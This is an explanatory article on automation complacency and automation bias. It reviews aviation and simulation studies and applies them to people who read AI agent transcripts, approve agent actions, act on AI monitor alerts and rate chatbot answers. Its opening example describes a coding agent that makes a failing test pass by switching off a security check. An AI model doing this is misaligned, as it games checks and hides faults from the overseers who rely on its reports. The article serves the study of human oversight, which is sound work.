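# Automation complacency and automation bias in the oversight of AI agents and the rating of AI outputs

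## What are automation complacency and automation bias?

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways a person overseeing an automated system can fail to catch its mistakes. Researchers first described them among pilots, and both are now relevant to people who supervise AI systems.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to upgrade a shop's payment software. The agent leaves a 300-step transcript of its commands, their results and its written reasoning. At step 212 a test fails, and the agent gets it to pass by switching off a security check. The engineer reads the first dozen steps, scrolls to the end, sees that all tests pass and accepts the work.

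Now suppose a rater has to judge a chatbot's answer to a question about tax law. The answer is fluent but wrong, and the rater can see that an automated grader has labeled it "correct". The rater could look up the rule in a minute or two, but finds nothing odd in the answer and agrees with the label.

The engineer's lapse is a typical case of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. The rater's lapse is automation bias, which means relying on an automated answer, alert or recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Both are overseers, a term that covers anyone who monitors an AI system, approves its actions or rates its outputs.

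The word "warrant" matters in the first definition because checking little is often sensible. Someone who skims a low-stakes draft from a reliable tool is not complacent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. Calling an overseer complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough, which is hard to set.

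### Omission and commission errors

The concept of automation complacency developed from research on supervisory control, in which a person watches an automated process and steps in when it fails, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Researchers developed the concept of automation bias while studying decision aids, which give a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation.

Research on decision aids sorts the resulting mistakes into two types. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an omission error as missing a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong directive. This can happen because the person never checks the other information, or sees that it disagrees but sides with the aid.

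In Skitka's laboratory task, students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. A panel on the screen displayed events and instructions on which button to press. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the panel was sometimes wrong. They made an omission error if they did nothing when a gauge entered its red zone and the panel showed no alert. They made a commission error if they pressed a button when the panel displayed an instruction to press it but the gauge read normal.

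Research on both complacency and automation bias covers omission errors. The student who missed the gauge may have watched the gauges too little, which is complacency, or may have taken the panel's silence to mean that nothing was wrong, which is automation bias. Either way, the record shows only that the student didn't press the button. The engineer's miss is also ambiguous, because the engineer may have accepted the passing tests at the end of the transcript as sufficient before doing any real checking. Skitka saw the overlap, and the study aimed in part to learn whether omission errors were specific to automated settings or reflected a general tendency toward complacency. Commission errors fit automation bias more clearly, because they require wrong advice.

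*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) later proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both failures. But researchers still dispute whether automation complacency and automation bias are distinct.

### Where the terms come from

"Complacency" is the older term. It entered the study of automation through aviation incident reports, which NASA began to collect systematically in the 1970s. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) defined it in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* as, roughly, self-satisfaction that can make a crew less watchful because they assume without good reason that all is well.

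Complacency is a weak explanation because an investigator who learns that a crew missed a warning can always say that the crew was complacent, often with no evidence except the miss itself. Earl Wiener, who studied pilots' use of automation, raised this problem in a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?", and called for experiments. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, raises the question again about safety investigations.

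The term "automation bias" comes from research on decision-making. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996 as using automated cues as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of vigilantly seeking information and processing it carefully. Later writers have used the term more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), applies it to any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would cover the engineer as well as the rater. This broader usage is common in writing on AI policy, but it obscures the difference between failing to look and letting the machine's answer decide.

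### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Both failures appear in the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on June 9 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. The cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

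The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known point, the heading and the speed, and ignores drift from wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot could not detect the change. The map on the bridge kept showing the ship on its planned track while wind and sea pushed the ship west. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

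For most of the voyage, the officers failed to monitor their instruments adequately. They plotted the ship's position every hour by copying coordinates from the receiver that displayed the warning letters. All of them knew what the letters meant, and all testified that they had not seen them. A separate radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C, gave the correct position where the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers on the last afternoon and found that their positions differed by about a mile. The NTSB still concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers, because regular comparison should have exposed the error.

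On the last evening, the displays also influenced how the officers interpreted other evidence. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it by eye, but he thought he did not need to confirm what it was because the GPS and the map agreed. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Lookouts told the officer who relieved him about a yellow light and then several high red lights, and he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. This second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had, because the GPS put the ship on track. Shortly before the ship grounded, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again acknowledged the report and did nothing.

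The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". It named their "overreliance" on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training and poor design of the bridge equipment. "Overreliance" covers both the letters the officers didn't read and the lookouts they disregarded, but the NTSB cited experiments on poor monitoring to explain the unread letters, and work by Mosier and Skitka on biased decisions to explain the reliance on the map.

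### What overseers of AI do

People who oversee AI systems now do four main jobs, and one person may do several of them in a day.

The engineer's job was to read a transcript. A transcript is a long record, often with a summary from the agent, and its reader must decide whether anything went wrong and what to do about it. For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers read the execution traces of agents that repair code, looking for security problems behind passing tests. They stopped when two consecutive batches of 50 traces yielded no new category. Even careful readers can disagree, as when two of them sorted 35 cases into true, partial and false findings and agreed on 28.

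Someone reading an agent's transcript cannot count on the agent to point out defects. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested 11 models on real software changes with a known risk of a defect that the task description did not mention. On average, the agents resolved 60.7% of the stated tasks but prevented only 14.8% of the unstated defects. An agent that has not foreseen a defect is unlikely to warn anyone about it. In everyday work, people may also read little of what an agent produces. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues would check a few functions and carry on without reading the generated code. Another did not look through much of an agent's work unless something was broken. Twelve people's recollections show that this happens, but not how common it is.

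An approval prompt gives the person much less to review. The agent stops before an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a message, and asks the person to allow or refuse it. The person sees the proposed action and perhaps a reason for it, and decides on that action alone. Whether the action is harmful may depend on earlier steps that the prompt does not show. For example, deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has copied its contents elsewhere, but the person may have to open the transcript to find out. Some of the same interviewees described approving commands without examining them.

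In the alert job, an AI monitor first reads another model's work and flags what looks wrong. The person sees a flag, often with a score or a short explanation, and decides whether the problem is real and whether to stop the agent. Between flags, the person sees nothing and decides, if only by default, whether to check the agent's work anyway. Researchers who study alarms call acting on a signal "compliance" and taking no action while the system gives no signal "reliance".

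The absence of a warning is hard to interpret. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, an automated check that software must pass before it ships, which finished in 48 seconds because it skipped the half of its work that was failing. A display that can show only "pass" or "fail" cannot show that a check never ran. The Royal Majesty had a similar fault. One alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the cable came loose, both figures came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The shallow-water alarm was set to zero meters.

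Rating is the fourth job. The rater sees a question and one or more finished answers, sometimes with a machine's verdict or critique attached, and decides whether an answer is correct or which answer is better. The rater has no process to watch or interrupt. The evidence needed to show that an answer is wrong is often not on the screen, so the rater must already know it or find it. Developers use these ratings to train and test models, so one rater's mistake can affect more than the answer being rated.

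### Trust, skill and long watches

Three other things can look like complacency or bias. One is trust, which is an attitude, whereas complacency and bias are failures in what people do. People's attitudes and behavior can differ. Skitka's students guessed that the panel's directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they trusted it less than it deserved. They still followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong directives. One user in *Looks Fine to Me* knew they were not checking enough and called it a problem of discipline, not awareness.

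Lack of skill is a separate problem. An engineer may open step 212, defer to no one, and still miss the fault because they do not know what the security check was for. Automation can cause this over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The officers on the Royal Majesty knew what "DR" meant but did not notice it, which was a failure of monitoring. They probably also had a gap in their training, not knowing that the position alarm could not detect this kind of fault.

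The last is the fall in detection over a long watch. Citing experiments by Mackworth from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. This decline comes with time and monotony, even when the display has no automation behind it. Complacency, by contrast, can set in when a person is busy. Parasuraman and Manzey found it under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

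A real watch can involve both, and the Royal Majesty's officers stood four-hour watches. But they returned to the GPS coordinates every hour to plot the ship's position, and they still missed the letters. Bainbridge had warned twelve years earlier that requiring operators to keep a log would not make them attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

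## What did the first experiments on each failure find?

The first experiments on automation complacency had conflicting results. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found almost none in a simulated radar room. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found a great deal in a flight simulation. Research on automation bias began at about the same time, when NASA tested electronic checklists with airline crews.

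### Monitoring an automated system

Thackray and Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had 40 students each watch a mock radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and a label beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant repeatedly comparing labels. Half the students had a computer aid that displayed a message when it detected such a pair. The researchers told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of their job. The aid missed two pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end.

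The 20 aided students caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two per student), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected the aided students to search less and so miss more. All nine misses came in the last half hour and were split about equally between the groups, which suggests that the long watch caused them.

The aid did slow the students down at first. The first time it missed a pair, the aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided students. On the second miss, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 28.2-second average covers a wide spread, because some of the aided students took far longer than the rest.

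Thackray and Touchstone thought that the students might have taken their role as backup seriously enough to stay alert. The task probably helped too, because both groups also had to look for labels in which three Xs had replaced the altitude. The aid never announced this fault, so even a student who trusted the aid completely had to keep scanning. The students also had no separate manual job to draw their attention from the screen.

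Parasuraman and colleagues gave such jobs to 40 people across two experiments. Participants used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main version, they steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while supervising an automated routine that watched a set of gauges for malfunctions and dealt with them. When the routine missed a malfunction, the person was supposed to notice and respond.

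The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions that it caught. The reliability stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some people and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. People detected 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to monitor, without the steering and fuel tasks, they detected nearly every failure, whether the reliability was constant or variable.

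The constant group included people whose automation missed almost half of the malfunctions. So people can monitor even a mediocre system badly if its performance is steady. This fits poorly with the common idea that complacency simply results from very good automation.

The variable group caught 82% of the malfunctions with the same gauges and workload as the constant group, so the constant group could have caught many more than the 33% it did. Because both groups used automation, the comparison can't show how many malfunctions people would have caught without it.

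### Rare failures and first failures

The automation in these sessions also failed far more often than most real systems do. Even the better version of the routine missed two of the 16 malfunctions that the simulation produced every ten minutes, and an airline pilot would switch off an autopilot that failed once every five minutes.

Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), using the same kind of simulation but with only one automation failure in a half-hour session, either early or late. Most people caught the failure when monitoring was their only task. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, only about half did, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late. The effect of workload therefore does not depend on an unrealistically high failure rate. The percentages are rough, however, because each person had only one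 failure to catch or miss.

A single failure is also a first failure. People tend to respond worst to the first failure after a period in which the automation has worked well, which is called the first-failure effect. There is a hint of it in the radar study, where the aided students were reliably slower only on the aid's first miss. Once people have seen the automation fail, they have a reason to watch it more closely. In an experiment with dozens of failures, participants have already seen the automation fail before most of them, so the results may understate how badly people would do with a system they have never seen fail.

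The 1993 results seem to contradict this, because people with constant automation went through dozens of failures and still missed most of them. One possible explanation is that a failure works as a warning only if the person notices it. Someone who misses two failures out of three will think the automation is better than it is. People with variable automation went through regular ten-minute stretches in which the automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions, which is harder to overlook.

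The first-failure effect is the more worrying of the two for someone overseeing a coding agent, because a new agent may complete a few hundred tasks before it does something seriously wrong. The overseer will have had very little practice at catching such mistakes.

### Where people were looking

People can miss a malfunction because they didn't look at the gauge or because they looked and didn't take it in. To distinguish the two, Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). An aid warned the controllers when aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, but at one point it failed to warn them of a conflict. The controllers who missed that conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. This evidence fits the definition of complacency well because it measures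 checking directly.

Putting the automated display where people were already looking did not fix poor monitoring in two experiments. In the earlier flight simulations, the automated gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks in the center. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the center, but people still monitored them poorly when the automation's reliability was constant. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the steering display, so that anyone steering had them in view, and found the same effect.

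There seem to be at least two ways to miss a failure on a display. Some of the controllers looked at the radar too little. The people in Duley's experiment looked in the right place and still missed failures, much as the Royal Majesty's officers missed the letters "DR". An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but the person may be attending to something else in the same spot. Someone who never looked at the decisive reading did not check it, but looking at it doesn't prove that they did. The same limit applies to records of which readings people opened in later process-control experiments.

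Another weakness of the eye-tracking result as evidence about causes is that the researchers did not assign some controllers to look less. Those who looked less and missed the conflict may have been less skilled, or busier at that moment, and might have missed it even without the aid.

### Following a checklist to the wrong engine

The first well-known result on decision aids came from a test of cockpit checklists. Crews can easily skip an item on a paper checklist, so NASA built two electronic versions in a flight simulator, which Degani and Palmer (1991) describe in *Electronic checklists*. In one, the crew had to acknowledge each item by hand. In the other, the system sensed which items were complete and marked them itself. A third group of crews used paper.

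*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied crews who had to shut down an engine. The checklist pointed to one engine, but the ordinary engine instruments indicated that it was recovering and that the other engine was damaged. Of the crews with the self-marking checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist.

Writers on automation bias often cite these figures, and unlike many later studies, this one had a comparison group without the automation. But the groups were probably tiny. Degani and Palmer tested twelve crews from one airline with the same three types of checklist, apparently in the same simulation. If the crews were split evenly, each group had four, and the result is three crews out of four against one out of four. If eight crews, four of which made the mistake, were divided at random into two groups of four,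 the gap would be at least that large about half the time. The result shows that trained airline crews can make this error, but it is very weak evidence of how much more often an electronic checklist leads to it.

The study also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who did the steps from memory. Mosier and colleagues concluded that both the self-marking checklist and working from memory discourage crews from gathering information. If that is right, part of the problem is not specific to machines, because a crew that knows a procedure by heart can also carry it out without looking at the engine.

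### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier then worked with Skitka and other colleagues on a study designed to measure automation bias directly, published in 1998 as *Automation Bias*. Pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated flights. The automation sometimes failed to do what they had set it to do, without any alert. Later it displayed a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal.

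The pilots missed 55% of the unannounced failures. Every pilot who got the false fire warning shut down the engine. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" evidence they would expect in a real fire but never saw in the simulator.

The 55% is hard to interpret, because no pilots flew the same flights without the automation. Pilots might have missed some of these events in an older cockpit too. The 100% is also weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It comes from a single false warning, and shutting down a working engine is usually much less dangerous than ignoring a fire, so a pilot who doubted the warning might sensibly have shut the engine down anyway.

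The false memories count against that defense, at least for the pilots who had them. A pilot who was only being careful would not have needed extra evidence, and could have reported that the other readings looked normal. These pilots seem to have believed there was a fire, though it is less clear when they came to believe it. They may have misread the instruments at the time, or they may never have looked at them and formed the false memories later, when someone asked for their reasons.

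In either case, the result makes it harder to learn how overseers work by interviewing them, because an overseer can sincerely report checking something that was never on the screen.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the missing comparison in an experiment published in 1999, which the trade magazine Aviation Today described in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The experiment appears to be the simulated-flight study in Skitka's NASA report. Half of the 80 students who took part had the panel, and the other half had only the map and gauges.

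Each student faced 100 events over eight trials, and the panel gave no alert for six events that needed a response. Students with the panel missed an average of 2.44 of these six, according to Skitka, and students without it missed 0.18. The events, the gauges and the joystick task were the same for both groups, so the panel caused the difference. This is the clearest evidence among the early studies that an aid can create omission errors that people would not otherwise make.

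Commission errors can't have a control group of this kind. A student with no panel has no wrong instruction to follow. Skitka could only count how many of the six wrong instructions each aided student followed. The average was about four, and 23% of the students followed all six. (The discussion in the NASA report gives the aided group's accuracy on the six events with no alert as 65%, but the report's own results make it 59%.)

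The students aided by the panel still did better overall. On average, they responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

| Events | With the panel | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel correct (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Panel silent when a response was needed (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Panel gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

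The panel helped its users respond correctly to about 11 more events but led them to err on about six others. The bottom right part of the comparison favors the unaided group, because nothing had happened in the six events it covers, and students without a panel were correct if they did nothing.

The students' checking was close to worthless as oversight, though they did better with the panel than alone. The panel was right on 88 events and wrong on 12, so a device that always did what the panel indicated would have scored 88. The students, who had perfect gauges to check the panel against, scored 88.67. They caught nearly half of the panel's mistakes but mishandled about five of the events it got right, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

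The aided students also did not use the attention they saved for something else. If they had checked the gauges less because they were steering, they should have steered better than the unaided group, and they did not. Both groups rated the work as equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard.

Skitka also gave the aided students a questionnaire about their attitudes at the end. Those who felt that the panel let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka's text and table disagree on how errors related to perceived reliability. According to the text, the students who thought the panel most reliable made the fewest errors, which it treats as a puzzle. But as the table is labeled, the students who thought the panel gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors (correlations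 of −0.35 and −0.44), which is easy to explain. Distrust may have led them to check. Or they may have checked for some other reason, caught more of the wrong instructions, and so given higher estimates on the questionnaire.

### Advice about ice

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Sarter and Schroeder tested how advice affected pilots' handling of in-flight icing. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can look alike from the cockpit but call for opposite responses, so bad advice could do real damage. Some pilots had an aid that identified the icing or recommended what to do, and others had no aid. The pilots with the aid handled the ice better than the others when its advice was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate.

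The icing study is stronger evidence than the false fire warning because comparison with its unaided group shows that the wrong advice itself did harm. A later attempt to repeat the study only partly reproduced the result. The study still gives good reason to think that wrong advice can be worse than none, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse.

### How the two bodies of work compare

The research on monitoring is strongest on workload. People monitored well when they had nothing else to do and badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Reports from real flights fit this pattern. Jones and Endsley (1996) analyzed 143 aviation incidents, as described in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research. The most common error was a failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley categorized over-reliance on automation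 separately, so most of these cases are evidence about distraction rather than complacency itself.

The early decision-aid experiments provide much less evidence about workload. Skitka's students always had to steer and the pilots always had to fly, so none of these studies tested whether people would stop following wrong instructions if they had no other tasks. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Riley, also in Gawron's review, in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a drifting marker. They could hand the sorting over to an automated system, and about 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. Delegating a task is not the same as believing a wrong answer, but the result suggests that busy people rely on automation more.

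A rater who judges one AI answer at a time has a single task. Based on the monitoring research, we would expect this rater to perform well. It is unclear whether the decision-aid research supports the same prediction, because those experiments had no single-task condition.

The two literatures also handled reliability differently. Parasuraman and colleagues varied it and found that whether it stayed constant made a large difference. Skitka kept it fixed, and the panel was wrong on 12 events in 67 minutes, or about once every five and a half minutes. That is close to the failure rate in the more reliable of the monitoring study's two constant conditions, and just as unrealistic. The pilots' false fire warning was a rarer kind of event, and all of the pilots acted on it. But Skitka's study and the pilot experiment differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that people resist a decision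 aid less when it is rarely wrong.

Experts are also prone to both failures. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were experienced, and so were the crews in the checklist study. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that both complacency and automation bias occur in novices and experts alike. Studies of radiologists who read mammograms with computer prompts also suggest this. But none of the early experiments gave experts and novices the same task under the same conditions and found no difference, and Riley's results suggest there may be one. After the automation failed, the proportion of students who used it did not fall. In a follow-up with pilots, one third kept using it the whole time it was failing, while the other two thirds stopped at some point.

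Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman wrote a 20-item questionnaire to measure this, with items about trust in things like cash machines. Prinzel and colleagues (2001), whose work Gawron also summarizes, gave it to 40 students and then had them do the three-task simulation. Students with high scores were worse at noticing automation failures and at steering. The steering result is odd if complacency means moving attention from the automated task to the manual ones. Scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as missing road signs (0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure a general tendency to mind-wander.

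The 2010 review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which makes sense if people get no feedback on the failures they miss. It also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is slightly too strong, since in another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about the two types of error made fewer commission errors, though no fewer omission errors.

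## How does one model explain both failures?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both failures to attention. A pilot who stops watching the gauges and one who shuts down an engine without checking its other readings have both ignored evidence they could have used. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that much of automation bias arises before people decide, when they take in information or fail to. Researchers had previously treated it mainly as a fault in how people decide.

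### From complacency potential to error

The model begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to attend less to a particular automated system. The system, the person and the task all contribute to it. Steady reliability increases it, which fits the finding that people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant. Favorable attitudes toward technology, which Singh's questionnaire is meant to measure, may increase it too.

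This tendency doesn't always show in behavior. In the early flight simulations, it showed only when people had other tasks besides monitoring the gauges.

When other tasks compete for a person's attention, the tendency starts to affect what they do. Their attention may become selective, so that they skip some of the evidence, or shallow, so that they look at it but take in little. Either way, they become less aware of what is going on. For example, the engineer who skims the coding agent's transcript goes on believing the security check is switched on.

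Inattention leads to an error only when the automation fails. If the agent's work is sound, an engineer who skims it and one who reads every step will both be right to accept it. If the automation fails by giving no warning, the inattentive person makes an omission error, and if it fails by giving wrong advice, they make a commission error.

The same lapse of attention can therefore cause either type of error, depending on how the automation fails, so a single model can explain both a missed gauge and a wrongly followed instruction. An overseer's record of errors is also weak evidence of how well they check, because someone who never checks a reliable agent may have a perfect record for months.

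### The two feedback loops

The model also has two feedback loops, which change how much a person checks over time. In one, each time the automation gets something right, the person trusts it a little more and checks it a little less. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to check even less next time. Some researchers call this "learned carelessness". More reliable automation makes it worse, because skipping a check has bad consequences less often.

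In the other loop, failure corrects the carelessness, because a person who experiences a failure trusts the automation less and checks it more. But this works only if the person finds out about the failure. If an agent's bad code leads to a security breach eight months later, the breach can't make the engineer more careful in the meantime. Failures are also rare with good automation. If an agent makes one serious mistake in 300 tasks, its overseer has 299 experiences that encourage carelessness for each one that could correct it, so the correction has to be much stronger to have any lasting effect.

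### Three routes to following wrong advice

A person can make a commission error in three ways. They may never open the evidence that the advice is wrong. They may open it but not process it (looking without seeing). Or they may process it but give it too little weight (discounting).

The Royal Majesty's officers may have done all three. They neglected the second receiver, did not read the letters "DR", and seem to have discounted the lookouts' reports, although people can also acknowledge a report without taking it in.

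Only discounting is a decision bias in the strict sense, because the person has the contrary evidence in mind and weighs it badly. Someone who never opened the evidence, or looked at it without taking it in, had nothing to weigh against the advice, so their problem is attention, as in complacency.

Definitions of automation bias often leave out people's failure to notice problems that a system doesn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Taken literally, that covers only people who discount such information, though the report's examples also include people who overlook unflagged problems.

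### A simulation that records what people check

To tell the three routes apart, researchers need to know at least which evidence a person opened. Manzey's laboratory in Berlin used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system normally keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range automatically. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and a red light comes on. The person has to work out the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected part of the system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the repair was the wrong one, the light stays red.

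An automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis, such as tank levels and gas flows, stay hidden until the person clicks on them. Each click shows one reading for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Meanwhile, the person has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

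The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, others require three or four, and the hardest require two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The researchers then calculated how much of this checking a person did before ordering a repair. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a score of this kind in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, where one means full verification and zero means no attempt to verify.

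This method largely answers Wiener's complaint that investigators infer complacency from the miss itself. The clicks show how much people check even when the aid is right, so researchers can measure complacency before anything goes wrong. The method also gives researchers a standard for how much checking is enough.

### What people opened before they went wrong

An AutoCAMS experiment published in 2008 tested whether poor checking leads to commission errors. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about one in five of the 24 participants followed it. Those who did had generally done little to check the aid's diagnoses. Others also checked too little but did not make the error, so poor checking raises the risk of a commission error but does not guarantee one.

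Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more afterwards than those who had only heard that it could fail. But only about five people followed the wrong diagnosis, which is too few to show much about whether the training prevented errors. The error rate also varies widely between experiments. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, which trained people on missed alarms, 74% followed a wrong diagnosis.

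Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failing to look at the evidence only partly explains why people follow wrong advice, though the results above suggest it is the usual reason. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning to run the system and passed a test on it. The next day, 42 of them worked with one of three versions of the aid, and the other 14 worked without it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks, followed by a wrong one.

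While the aid worked, students using it diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group over the same blocks. They also checked it well, opening 93.5% of the necessary readings on average. They skipped checks mainly when checking was laborious, doing 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students whose aid also carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip the test adjustments.

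Even so, 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. This suggests that the aid caused most of the errors. Skitka's study had no such comparison for commission errors. In this study, the unaided students also had to name a fault, so the researchers could see how often people made mistakes without the aid.

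Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had done all the necessary checks and seven had not. As a group, students who made the error had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who avoided it. But the students who avoided it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others went through the same readings at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign of looking without seeing. They thought discounting was unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. But the timing fits other explanations too. A student who saw the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would also have kept to the usual pace. And the successful students may have slowed down because they had already noticed that something was wrong.

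The researchers also considered this evidence inconclusive, so they ran a second experiment that tested what people remembered. This time, 88 students worked with the version of the aid that carried out repairs. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to each other. (The recall results first appeared in a 2010 paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, which covers the same 88 students and so is not separate evidence.)

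Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth could report all the contradictory evidence but gave no clear reason for following the aid. Forgetting was much less common among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four of whom could not recall everything they had checked.

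Three of the students with poor recall said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It had been much lower. They may have clicked on the reading without taking it in, then later recalled what they had expected to see. Or they may have taken in the number and later misremembered it in a way that fitted their decision, as the pilots may have done after the false fire warning. Questions asked after the decision can't fully distinguish between these possibilities.

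Still, the results support the view that most commission errors involve attention. Ten of the 11 students who erred either had not opened the evidence or could not report it, and only one clearly discounted it. But 11 errors are very few, and the students had little reason to discount the evidence, because the readings were unambiguous and they knew how to interpret them. Discounting may be much more common when the evidence is open to argument, as it often is for someone rating a chatbot's legal advice.

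### How well the loops hold up

The second experiment also tested the two feedback loops. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

This is good evidence for the loop in which failure makes people more careful. Among the students who worked the longer session, those who saw the aid fail early trusted it much less, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore their trust. Their checking stayed high even as their trust recovered. While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen it fail. One failure therefore had a lasting effect on behavior, at least over two hours.

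The failure was also hard to overlook, because the light stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair. Many failures of AI systems produce no such signal.

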